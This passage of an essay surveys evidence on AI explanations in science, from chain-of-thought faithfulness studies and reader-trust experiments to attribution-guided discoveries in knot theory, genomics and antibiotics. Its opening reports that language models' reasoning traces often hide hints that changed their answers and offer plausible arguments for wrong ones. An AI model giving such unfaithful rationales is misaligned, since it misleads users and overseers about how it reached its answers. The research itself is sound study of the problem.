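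*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) made this kind of test well known. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the correct option in every worked example was (A). These cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers, and only one of the 426 such explanations the team read mentioned the cue.

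Those models are long out of date, and neither was trained in extended reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on models with that training. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. That is a large improvement on one in 426, but most traces still left out a hint that had changed the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems without planting anything. A model might answer yes both when asked whether one thing is larger than another and when asked the reverse, with an argument each time.

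These rates apply to particular models and hints, and newer models may do better or worse. A trace that mentions the hint may still omit other influences. The same test is easy to apply in science. Suppose a team asks a language model to classify tissue images, and the file names of the diabetic samples contain "T2D". The model could get the diagnosis from the file name but write that it had noticed enlarged fat clusters beside the islets. A reader would take this for an observation, or even a discovery. The team can check by renaming the files and seeing whether the classifications change.

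Readers are bad at telling whether an explanation came from the process that produced the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people answers from DeepSeek R1 with different kinds of text. Some saw R1's own reasoning trace, and 56.5% of their responses rated it as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. Others saw an argument by a different model, DeepSeek V3, which was told to explain why the answer was correct. V3 played no part in producing the answer, yet 83% of responses rated its argument as helpful. Palod and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues (2024) in which people trusted unfaithful explanations shown on their own as much as faithful ones.

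Companies often show users a summary of the reasoning trace instead of the trace. The summary is one step further removed from the model's computation, and even a perfect summary lacks whatever the trace left out.

### What prose does to readers' decisions

Most experiments on readers involve the second kind of text. A person sees an AI's answer, with or without an explanation, and then makes a decision that the researchers can mark as right or wrong. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which the AI is right, $c$ the share of those cases in which the reader is right too, and $r$ the share of the AI's mistakes on which the reader nevertheless gets the correct answer. Then

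$$\text{reader's accuracy}=a\,c+(1-a)\,r.$$

Overreliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong, lowers $r$. An explanation that helps people judge the answer should raise $c$ or $r$ without lowering the other. One that only persuades them will raise $c$ and lower $r$. Such an explanation can still raise overall accuracy if the AI is usually right, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether people understood the answer.

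*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 257 medical students each worked through 15 cases where they had to choose one of five drugs. They divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw GPT-4o's advice and divided the points again. Half the students also saw an explanation. GPT-4o was right in 73.4% of the cases in the question bank, while the students scored 61.7% on similar questions without help.

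When the advice was right, explanations raised the probability that students gave to the correct drug by 6.3 percentage points. When it was wrong, explanations lowered it by 4.9 points. The average effect is

$$0.734\times 6.3-0.266\times 4.9\approx 3.3,$$

so the explanations helped overall. If the two effects stayed the same, they would help on average as long as the AI was right more than 44% of the time. *AI Transparency Paradox*, another version of the study, gives the effects as 4.3 and −4.6 points, which reduces the average gain to about 1.9 and raises the break-even point to 52%.

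Khanna and colleagues explain the pattern with Bayes' rule. A student who has no idea starts with 20% on each drug. If she knows that the AI is right 73% of the time, and that its errors fall evenly on the other four drugs, she should move to 73% on the drug it recommends. Suppose a fluent explanation makes her double the weight of the recommendation. Her new probability is

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.73\times 2}{0.2\times 0.73\times 2+0.8\times 0.27/4}\approx 0.84.$$

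It rises by 11 points whether the AI is right or wrong, because the explanation is equally fluent in both cases.

This account describes the students only roughly. Those who saw explanations changed their probabilities as if the AI were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% when it was wrong. They trusted it too much in both cases, but they could evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent, so Khanna and colleagues' statement that readers can't distinguish helpful from misleading guidance is too strong.

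The harm from misleading explanations can also outweigh the benefit from correct ones. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students in which misleading explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. A trial of that size could easily miss a gain as small as the one Khanna and colleagues measured.

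Experience seems to protect people from being misled by wrong explanations. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from images. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, explanations from a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale. This fits the earlier finding that neuroscience experts were unimpressed by irrelevant brain scans. It's less reassuring for new discoveries, such as a tissue pattern recently found with a neural network, because nobody has years of practice in recognising them.

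Marusich and colleagues tested whether an explanation's writing style matters. Each of their 320 participants judged 20 cases, deciding either whether a pupil would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters also saw an explanation it wrote in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each combination of task and style had 40 participants.

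Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44), but people followed the AI more often when they had an explanation. This increase was clearly significant only for neutral explanations. The extremely persuasive explanations, some of which used exaggerated and manipulative language, had less effect, perhaps because readers noticed. An exploratory analysis suggested that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones.

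The unchanged accuracy is what we should expect from persuasion. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time. If an explanation makes people follow it 5 percentage points more often, both when it is right and when it is wrong, accuracy changes by only

$$0.7\times 5-0.3\times 5=2$$

points. The experiment could easily have missed that, so it doesn't show that the explanations had no effect on accuracy. But any benefit was small, and it may have come from deferring to a fairly good predictor.

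### More confidence, but not always more overreliance

The evidence that prose makes people more confident is fairly consistent. Among students in Khanna and colleagues' study, explanations raised certainty from 0.840 to 0.886 even when the AI was wrong, on a scale from 0.2 (equal probabilities) to 1. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people who read language models' default explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

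It is less certain that prose generally makes people miss errors. Palod and colleagues gave 125 people difficult physics, chemistry and mathematics questions from an Indian university entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers, four of which were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
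|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The table supports this weakly for the one-sided argument and not at all for the trace. People who saw the trace accepted far more of the correct answers and no more of the wrong ones. Their measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest for people who saw no explanation.

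The arguments for and against look best because they improved both columns. But each group gave only about 100 judgments on wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is at least 7 percentage points. The drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) coined the title term for explanations that increase people's confidence and reliance without reliably making them more accurate. In their first study, 27 people solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a three-by-three pattern. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a heat map or a prose explanation. Average accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, stayed almost the same after the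 AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

In the second study, 100 people in five groups solved puzzles on which the AI was right 60% of the time. Those who saw explanations in prose recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the probability the AI gave each option. The reported difference in error recovery between groups was highly significant (p < 0.001), but the test apparently included an automated policy and people with no AI support, who were only 24.6% accurate, so it couldn't show that the kinds of support differed from one another.

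The first study is another reason for caution, because when the AI was wrong, people's accuracy was 33.67% both before and after the explanation. The wrong answer may have misled people, but the explanation didn't measurably make this worse. Cohen and colleagues also make the more cautious claim that the effect of prose depends on the task, and their third study is the main evidence for it.

### Arguments that readers can check

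For that study, 80 people answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was again right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answer scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its explanation scored 72.5%. They accepted more of the correct answers (89.2% compared with 62.5%) and recovered from more of the errors (47.5% compared with 27.5%). The two figures fit the formula:

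$$0.6\times 89.2+0.4\times 47.5\approx 72.5.$$

Persuasion can't explain a gain in both. The participants also did better than the AI, which no other group in the study did. The paper gives the same test statistic for accuracy and error recovery, so one may be a copying mistake. Each group also had only 20 people. But the difference of 24 percentage points in accuracy is large.

The most likely reason is that the explanations contained something readers could check. An LSAT question includes all the information needed to answer it, so a careful reader can notice when an explanation relies on a step that doesn't follow from the passage. Cohen and colleagues suggest a related cause, that prose suits a verbal task, whereas readers of a visual puzzle have to translate sentences back into shapes.

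A survey by Fok and Weld supports the first reason. According to *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), the survey found that in most AI applications, explanations don't help people and AI do better together unless they help people verify the answer. Palod and colleagues' results fit this. Among people who thought they might solve a problem with more time, those with no explanation were right 47.4% of the time, those with a summary 51.8%, and those with the full trace 61.7%. The summary removes many of the steps that people could check. These subgroups are small, though.

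A correct explanation can accompany a wrong answer, so checking the explanation isn't always enough to check the answer. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with text explanations, image explanations, both or neither. Text explanations led participants to rely too much on the AI. They improved performance when the explanation and the AI's advice were both right or both wrong, because participants could then fairly judge one by the other. When the AI was wrong but the explanation contained correct information, participants tended to accept the wrong advice. For example, a report might correctly describe a shadow in the left lung but recommend the wrong diagnosis.

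The paragraph about the river has this structure. A hydrologist who checks the physics will find, correctly, that warm weather melts snow, but that is not evidence about whether the network represents melting or whether its forecast of 70 is good.

### Making the prose easier to check

The simplest precaution is to print the raw scores, the input values and the baseline beside the narrative. A reader can then see that there was almost no rain and that the clause about dry soil makes no sense. This won't help someone who can't read a SHAP score, but the narrative can explain how to read one without adding a mechanism.

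Each clause should also link to whatever supports it, and the writer should delete any clause that has no link. In the river paragraph, "snow added 18" would link to the score, and "by melting it" would link either to a run of the network without snow or to a hydrology textbook. The run would test whether the clause is true of the network, while the textbook would show only that it is true of rivers, so the link should make clear whether it supports a claim about the network or about rivers. There is some evidence that sources help. Palod and colleagues report that Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, whereas sources reduced their reliance on incorrect ones. Links help only if someone follows them, and a language model can attach a real source to a claim that the source doesn't support, so somebody has to check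 at least a sample of the links.

When a language model justifies its own answer, there are no scores to link the explanation to. The team can still run the hint test, or change the fact the model gives as its reason and see whether the answer changes. If the model attributes its diagnosis to enlarged fat clusters but gives the same diagnosis after the team shrinks them, the enlargement was at least not necessary for the diagnosis.

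Showing the AI's confidence can help people decide when to doubt it, but only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers with a stated probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. On the visual puzzles in Cohen and colleagues' study, the probabilities followed the AI's accuracy fairly well. People who saw the probabilities scored 60.5%, compared with 57.0% for those who saw prose. On the LSAT questions, the language model gave nearly all the probability to its chosen answer even when it was wrong. People who saw those probabilities scored 47.0%, slightly less than those who saw only the answer.

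Combining probabilities with prose may even backfire. When Khanna and colleagues' AI was wrong, adding an explanation reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points if the AI gave a single recommendation, and by 6.6 points if it gave its top two drugs with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the probabilities leave readers unsure and the explanation then resolves that doubt. They don't seem to have checked whether the probabilities were calibrated, so this is evidence against stated probabilities in general rather than calibrated ones. Palod and colleagues, citing Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), note that even calibrated confidence shows only how often answers at a given level are wrong, not which ones.

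Another precaution is to have readers commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues found that both laypeople and physicians did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its suggestion first. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the findings favour interfaces that ask for an initial hypothesis. But every student in Khanna and colleagues' experiment entered probabilities before seeing the advice, and wrong explanations still misled them, though committing first may have reduced the harm.

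It may do little for people who aren't sure of their first answer. In Cohen and colleagues' first study, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence in their own answer was 1 out of 5, and 35.9% when it was 5. Scientists who study an unfamiliar pattern will often have low confidence in their answers, and those with high confidence may be wrong.

A scientist can commit to a test, as well as to an opinion, before reading an explanation. The hydrologist could write down what result she would expect from the run without snow if the network represents melting. She could then do the run and compare the result with her note before reading the language model's account of why the river is high.

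## From explanation to hypothesis to experiment

Running the network without snow would show the hydrologist how it uses temperature, but she needs measurements from the river to find out whether melting snow raised it. Snowmelt and rain usually contain different proportions of a heavy form of oxygen, so she could use water samples to estimate how much of the flow came from each.

Oh and Jin argue that an explanation needs support from outside the model even to count as a serious hypothesis about nature. That support can come from established theory, from similar systems whose workings scientists already know, or from experiments on the phenomenon. They leave open what makes such evidence good.

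Much of the answer is that the evidence should be likely if the hypothesis is true and unlikely if a rival is true. For a hypothesis $H$, a rival $R$ and a result $E$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(R\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(R)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid R)}.$$

Let $H$ be the hypothesis that fat cells damage nearby islets in the pancreas, and let $R$ be the rival hypothesis that surgeons happened to take tissue from a fattier part of the organ in patients with diabetes. Suppose these are the only two possibilities and $H$ starts with a probability of 20%. A team then finds fat close to the islets of diabetic patients at a second hospital, where surgeons choose tissue in the same way. That result was 90% likely under either hypothesis, so the probability of $H$ stays at 20%.

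The team then compares only samples from the same part of the pancreas, and the difference is still there. If $H$ made this result 90% likely and $R$ only 10%, the odds of $H$ rise to 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. In reality there are more rival explanations. For example, diabetes might cause fat to build up around the islets, and this comparison could not rule that out.

### A conjecture about knots

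In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians describe knots with invariants, quantities that stay the same however you bend the loop without cutting it. Some invariants are geometric and describe the curved space around the knot. Others are algebraic, such as the signature $\sigma$, an integer. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, looked for a connection between the two kinds.

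They trained a network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric invariants. It was right for 78% of unseen knots, compared with a baseline of 25%, and was never off by more than 2. To see which invariants mattered, they took the gradient of the network's error with respect to each one and averaged the gradient's size over the dataset. The three that stood out were the real and imaginary parts of a complex number $\mu$ and a length $\lambda$, which together describe the shape of a doughnut-like surface around the knot.

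The team didn't rely on the gradient alone. They trained a new network on just these three numbers, and it did as well as the original. The mathematicians then combined the three into a new quantity,

$$\mathrm{slope}(K)=\mathrm{Re}(\lambda/\mu),$$

and found that a linear model using only the slope also reached 78%. Twice the signature is roughly equal to the slope. For a knot called 12a52, for example, the slope is about −18.6 and twice the signature is −16.

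Their first conjecture was that the volume of the space around the knot limits the difference:

$$|2\sigma(K)-\mathrm{slope}(K)|<c_1\,\mathrm{vol}(K)+c_2.$$

Several large datasets supported the conjecture, including about 1.7 million knots from a census and another million random ones. The team then generated about 36,000 knots of a special form to look for counterexamples, and found some.

Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, show how the difference between the slope and twice the signature can outgrow the volume. Their example takes three strands of a knot that run in the same direction and twists them together many times. Each further full twist lowers the slope by about 9 and twice the signature by about 8, so the difference grows by about 1. After a thousand twists the difference is about a thousand, while the volume stays below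 a fixed limit, so no choice of $c_1$ and $c_2$ makes the bound hold for every number of twists.

They proved a corrected version:

$$|2\sigma(K)-\mathrm{slope}(K)|\le c\,\frac{\mathrm{vol}(K)}{\mathrm{inj}(K)^3}.$$

The injectivity radius, $\mathrm{inj}(K)$, measures roughly how wide the space around the knot is at its narrowest place. Heavy twisting creates a very narrow place, which makes the right-hand side large enough. The injectivity radius also had one of the next-highest attribution scores.

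The theorem doesn't depend on the network or the gradient, because anyone can check the proof without them. The gradient only had to help the mathematicians find something worth proving. The failed conjecture also shows that 36,000 cases chosen to expose an error can be more useful than millions of ordinary ones.

The same project also produced a result about symmetry groups. Over ten retrainings, attribution consistently highlighted certain edges of large graphs more often than expected, which led the mathematicians to a way of dividing the graphs. They proved that one such division always gives the answer they wanted. They checked the stronger claim, that every such division does, on about 3 million graphs and a sample of over 130,000 larger ones, but left it as a conjecture.

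Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, thinks deep learning played a small role in the knot result. There were only about twelve inputs, three of them mattered, and the relation was simple, so he expects ordinary statistics would have found it. This is plausible, though he argues it from the form of the problem and doesn't report trying it. *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022) calls the theorem perhaps the most impressive result of machine learning in the study of knots. Both can be right, since the theorem's value doesn't depend on whether a simpler tool could have suggested it.

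### Editing the genome to test a rule

Biologists can test a hypothesis about a cell by changing the cell, though they can't prove it like a theorem. Proteins called transcription factors control genes by binding to DNA, usually at short sequences called motifs. In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) studied how one motif affects binding at another. They trained a network, BPNet, to predict from 1,000 bases of DNA exactly where four of these proteins bind in mouse embryonic stem cells.

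An attribution method scored how much each base contributed to the predicted binding, and the team grouped high-scoring sequences into motifs. They then inserted motifs into random DNA at various distances from each other and recorded the network's predictions. A motif for the protein Sox2 raised the predicted binding of another protein, Nanog, at a nearby motif, but a Nanog motif had no effect on the predicted binding of Sox2.

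So far, this is only a fact about the network. The corresponding hypothesis about cells is that Sox2 helps Nanog bind but Nanog doesn't help Sox2. Each rival account predicts a different combination of results when an experimenter breaks one protein's motif and measures the other protein's binding.

| Account | Nanog binding after breaking the Sox2 motif | Sox2 binding after breaking the Nanog motif |
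|---|---|---|
| The proteins bind independently | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Each helps the other | Falls | Falls |
| Only Nanog helps Sox2 | Unchanged | Falls |
| Only Sox2 helps Nanog | Falls | Unchanged |
| **Result in the cells** | **Fell** | **Unchanged** |

The team used CRISPR genome editing to change two bases in either the Sox2 or the Nanog motif in living cells, making three separate cell lines for each change. Nanog binding almost vanished around the broken Sox2 motif and also fell at the intact Nanog motif nearby. Binding at known sites elsewhere in the genome stayed the same, so the drop wasn't a general effect of editing the cells.

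This is strong evidence that the rule holds at the edited site. But the team edited only one region, which they chose because it contained both motifs and a striking pattern of Nanog binding. The evidence that the rule holds across the genome still comes mostly from the network and binding data from unedited cells.

The striking pattern was that Nanog bound best when the distance between its motif and a partner's was a multiple of about 10.5 bases, the length of one turn of the DNA helix. Avsec and colleagues propose that the proteins may touch when they sit on the same side of the helix, or that Nanog may prefer DNA wound around a nucleosome (a spool of proteins that packs DNA), where only one side of the helix faces outwards.

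The edits left the spacing between the motifs unchanged, so they didn't test the rhythm directly. Someone could do that by inserting 5 bases between two motifs, about half a turn, and then 10 or 11. Binding should fall after the shorter insertion and recover after the longer one. Both accounts would explain this result, so telling them apart would take another experiment, for instance measuring binding in a test tube on bare DNA, which has no nucleosomes. The rhythm should persist there if it comes from the proteins touching each other, and disappear if it comes from the nucleosomes.

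The team found that 83% of the most common exact distances between motifs came from remains of ancient viruses, which had copied themselves around the genome and carried the same spacing with them. So the fact that two motifs often occur at exactly the same distance doesn't by itself show that the distance helps the proteins cooperate. The team also looked for a combined Sox2–Nanog motif that earlier researchers had reported, and found no sign in their data that the proteins used it.

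### Antibiotics picked by their fragments

In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Wong and colleagues (2023) measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, and how toxic they were to human cells. They trained neural networks on the results and used them to predict these properties for about 12 million other compounds. For promising compounds, a search method removed parts of the molecule to find a small fragment that the networks still scored as active. The researchers used these fragments to group the compounds into possible new classes of antibiotic.

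In laboratory tests of 283 compounds, active compounds were more common in the classes suggested by fragments. One class worked against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria and reduced infections in mice.

The laboratory and mouse results show that these compounds act against bacteria, and would do so even if every fragment were wrong. The higher success rate within the suggested classes is evidence that the fragments were useful for choosing compounds. To establish that a fragment causes the activity, chemists have to compare nearly identical molecules with and without it.

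According to the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong considers the evidence fairly strong that the compounds kill bacteria by disrupting the proton motive force, the difference in charge and acidity across the cell membrane from which bacteria draw energy. A fragment marked by a network can't reveal this mechanism, because the network was given only molecules and measurements of growth and toxicity.

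Stokes and colleagues had found an earlier antibiotic candidate, halicin, with an unexplained network, and their laboratory experiments on its mechanism also pointed to the proton motive force. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* nevertheless presents the newer work as an advance over a discovery that lacked a mechanistic explanation. The explained fragments helped chemists recognise a class of related molecules, which is useful for designing further drugs, but in both projects the mechanism came from experiments. When the Broad Institute announced the newer results, there was still no evidence in people, and the nonprofit Phare Bio was only planning a closer analysis of the compounds' chemistry and possible clinical use.

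### Perfect scores from the wrong chemistry

The imaginary network that recognised benzene rings by their chlorine atoms has real counterparts. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018), McCloskey, Taly and colleagues made up 16 rules for whether a molecule "binds" to a protein. One rule required the molecule to contain a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl ring. The team labelled real molecules by each rule and trained two kinds of network on the labels.

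For the three-group rule, the team tried to avoid shortcuts by including 1,200 molecules for each of the eight possible combinations of present and absent groups. One kind of network reached an AUROC of 0.995 on held-out molecules. The team then used integrated gradients to check whether the atoms named in the rule scored higher than the other atoms, and the AUROC for this was only 0.70.

The scores could have landed on the wrong atoms because of a flaw in either the attribution method or the network, so the team altered some of the affected molecules. In one, they changed the wrongly highlighted atoms and put an extra carbon between them and the amine. The molecule still contained all three groups, but the predicted probability of binding fell from 0.97 to 0.20. Under a different rule, a small change to another molecule lowered the prediction from 0.97 to 0.018, although the molecule still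 satisfied the rule. The team found at least one such failure for every rule on which the attribution had scored poorly. The attribution maps had therefore correctly shown what the networks were using to make predictions, and the networks had learned the wrong chemistry.

McCloskey and colleagues turned this into a test that a laboratory can run before any experiment. Chemists write down their hypothesis about what makes a molecule bind and label the molecules in their real dataset as if it were true. They then train a network on these labels and check whether the attribution recovers the hypothesis. When the team did this for ADRB2, a protein that asthma drugs target, the network made perfect predictions on held-out molecules but also predicted binding for other molecules that broke the hypothesized rule.

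If the test fails, the dataset and network can't reliably separate the hypothesized feature from others that happen to accompany it, and the chemists need more varied molecules or a simpler model. If the test succeeds, the chemists know that their method could have detected the hypothesized pattern, but the hypothesis may still be false because they supplied the labels themselves.

### Two claims that still need an experiment

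The pancreas study passed one important external check, direct measurement of the tissue, but Klein and colleagues took the measurements from the same 100 donors whose images they had used to train and test the networks. If the 35 donors with diabetes had more fat near their islets by chance, the networks could have learned to use the fat, the maps would have highlighted it, and the regression would have found the same chance association. Repeating the test on new donors would be fairer.

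To test the direction of the effect, researchers could also grow healthy islets beside fat cells and compare their insulin secretion with that of islets grown alone. Secretion should be lower beside fat cells if they damage islets, and the same if diabetes only causes fat to build up. Islets in a dish have no blood supply or nerves, so finding no difference would be weaker evidence than finding lower secretion.

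The 2025 preprint *ChromBPNet* extends BPNet's approach to chromatin accessibility, which is how open a stretch of DNA is to proteins. The networks found a fairly small set of motifs that was enough to predict accessibility in several cell lines, in agreement with earlier research. The preprint also reports that FOS and TEAD motifs together raise accessibility by more than the sum of their separate effects if they have the right spacing and orientation. That analysis changes sequences on a computer, so by itself it lacks an experimental test like the one Avsec and colleagues ran by editing living cells.

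*Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility* adds a partial check by comparing the motifs from two networks, one trained on accessibility and the other on measurements of protein binding. An error in one kind of measurement is unlikely to appear in the other, so agreement is some evidence that a motif isn't a measurement error. But both networks learned from the same 154,827 stretches of DNA in the same type of cell, so anything unusual about those stretches could cause the same error in both.

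### Keeping discovery and confirmation apart

A team can avoid the problem with the 100 donors by dividing its data before it trains anything. It uses one part to train networks, draw maps and look for ideas, and leaves the other untouched until it has a hypothesis. If it runs independent tests on 20 tissue structures unrelated to diabetes, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% threshold is about 64%. If it then tests only the most striking structure on the untouched data, the chance of a false alarm returns to 5%. The team has to divide the data by donor, because if images from one person end up in both parts, a chance pattern in the first can reappear in the second. Holding back half of the 100 donors also increases the standard error by about 40%, and with only 17 or 18 diabetic donors in each half, it may be better to collect data from new donors.

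Preregistration commits the team to a prediction about nature before it sees the data that will test it. A useful prediction for the pancreas might read: "In 60 new donors, with all samples from the tail of the organ, islets will lie at least 10 micrometres closer to fat cells in donors with diabetes than in donors without it, after adjusting for body mass index." The preregistration should also state what would count against the hypothesis, such as a 95% confidence interval for the difference that lies entirely below 10 micrometres. Without that criterion, a team that finds a difference of 2 micrometres can still claim success.

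The team should report the hypotheses it discarded, as well as the methods and baselines it tried. If it turned to fat cells only after the maps had suggested nerves and then blood vessels, and both ideas had failed, readers need to know that. This would take little work if the analysis software kept a log automatically.

Replication by another laboratory catches problems that none of these checks can. Rerunning the same code on the same images would reproduce any error in the staining, but a group using its own donors and stains might not repeat it. Avsec and colleagues used three cell lines per mutation, which guards against a chance result in one line, though all the lines came from the same project.

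Reporting checklists help readers see which of these precautions a team took. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2024) is a 32-item checklist for research that uses machine learning. It covers topics such as where the data came from, whether information leaked from the test set into training, and which populations the results apply to. One item calls for researchers to justify that each input is legitimate for the task, which might have exposed some of the shortcuts in the COVID-19 X-rays.

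None of the list's eight modules covers explanations, so a team that follows it could report one map without mentioning the others it discarded. The team should also report the attribution method and baseline, the number of retrained networks, the null models, the discarded explanations and the test on the phenomenon.

### Freedom to explore

Scientists may object that discoveries don't follow a plan. Davies and colleagues describe mathematicians going back and forth, changing the inputs, the examples and the conjecture as they learn. They didn't expect the edges that attribution highlighted in the symmetry graphs, and it wasn't obvious at first why those edges should matter, so a plan written in advance would not have mentioned them.

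This is a good argument against preregistering exploration, but the safeguards apply only to confirmation. A team can explore its discovery data freely and doesn't have to write down a prediction until it has one. If the confirmation data contain another surprise, the team can explore that too, but it then needs fresh data to confirm what it finds.

Mathematicians have an advantage here because a proof confirms a conjecture no matter how many others they tried first. In biology, testing 50 hypotheses on data from the same donors weakens the evidence for each one.

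The objection is stronger when almost no fresh data exist, as with a rare disease that has only a few dozen known patients. Holding back half of the patients' data might make any discovery impossible. Researchers can reasonably use all of it for exploration, provided they publish the result as a hypothesis and state what evidence would test it.

### Whether the successes are a selected sample

Davis asks how many experiments with different inputs the mathematicians ran in the symmetry project and how many worked, because without those numbers nobody can tell how much the networks narrowed the search. He also warns that AI has a history of impressive successes on one task that nobody could repeat on another. He points out that the work became famous because it used AI, which gives everyone involved a reason to exaggerate the AI's part.

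Selection affects what we can conclude about the method more than a well-tested result. The knot theorem would still be true if a thousand similar projects had failed, but those failures would mean that attribution rarely leads to theorems.

Selection also affects how many published experimental results are true. Suppose explanations suggest 200 hypotheses, of which 20 are true. If experiments detect 80% of the true ones and wrongly support 5% of the false ones, they give 16 correct successes and 9 mistaken ones. Someone who reads only about the 25 successes might think that explanations are nearly always right, when only 20 of the 200 hypotheses they suggested were true.

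Repeating all 25 experiments with the same error rates would leave about 13 successes, roughly 97% of them correct. This assumes the mistakes were due to chance. Repetition would not remove a shared confound, such as the surgeons' habits.

BPNet has succeeded more than once. *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* applied it to other proteins in a different kind of mouse stem cell, and the network again suggested combinations of motifs. But people are more likely to publish a reuse that worked, so the success rate can't be estimated from published papers. A laboratory could measure it by registering every hypothesis it takes from an explanation and reporting the result of each test. It should also test an equal number of hypotheses chosen without explanations, for example by experts or from the model's predictions alone. Without that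 comparison, a success rate of 20% could mean that the explanations helped, did nothing or made things worse.

The known successes also come from fields where testing is quick. A computer can generate thousands of knots to attack a conjecture, and a chemist can put a compound in a dish of bacteria. In fluid mechanics, Vinuesa and colleagues describe a project that used SHAP to find the most important structures in a turbulent flow and rewarded a learning controller accordingly, with very effective results. Diabetes, however, takes years to develop, and nobody can remove the fat cells from around a living patient's islets. Maps of the pancreas could lead to false hypotheses as often as maps of molecules do, and researchers would take much longer to find out.

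## Models built to be interpretable as an alternative

A scientist who can read a model directly doesn't need a separate explanation, which could be unfaithful to the model and mislead them. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use interpretable models wherever mistakes do serious harm. Her examples come mostly from courts, hospitals and lenders, but her argument applies to science too.

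An explanation that matched a model completely would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it misleads on the other 10%, and users generally can't tell which. Even an explanation that reproduces the outputs well may use different features from the model. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores from COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so the linear model could have reproduced the scores by using race even if COMPAS did not.

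She would rather search for an accurate model that is also small, by minimising

$$\frac{\text{training cases misclassified}}{n}+\lambda\times\text{size of the model}.$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, a further rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. A program called CORELS solved this problem for data from a Florida county and produced three rules. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs over 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain an error.

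### Accuracy on tables of data

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, particularly when the data have meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by examining the models to find and correct problems in the data.

Rule lists are only one option. A generalised additive model allows smoother relationships. As *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) explains, its prediction is a sum of separate functions, most of which depend on one feature and some on a pair:

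$$h(x)=\sum_i g_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j} g_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

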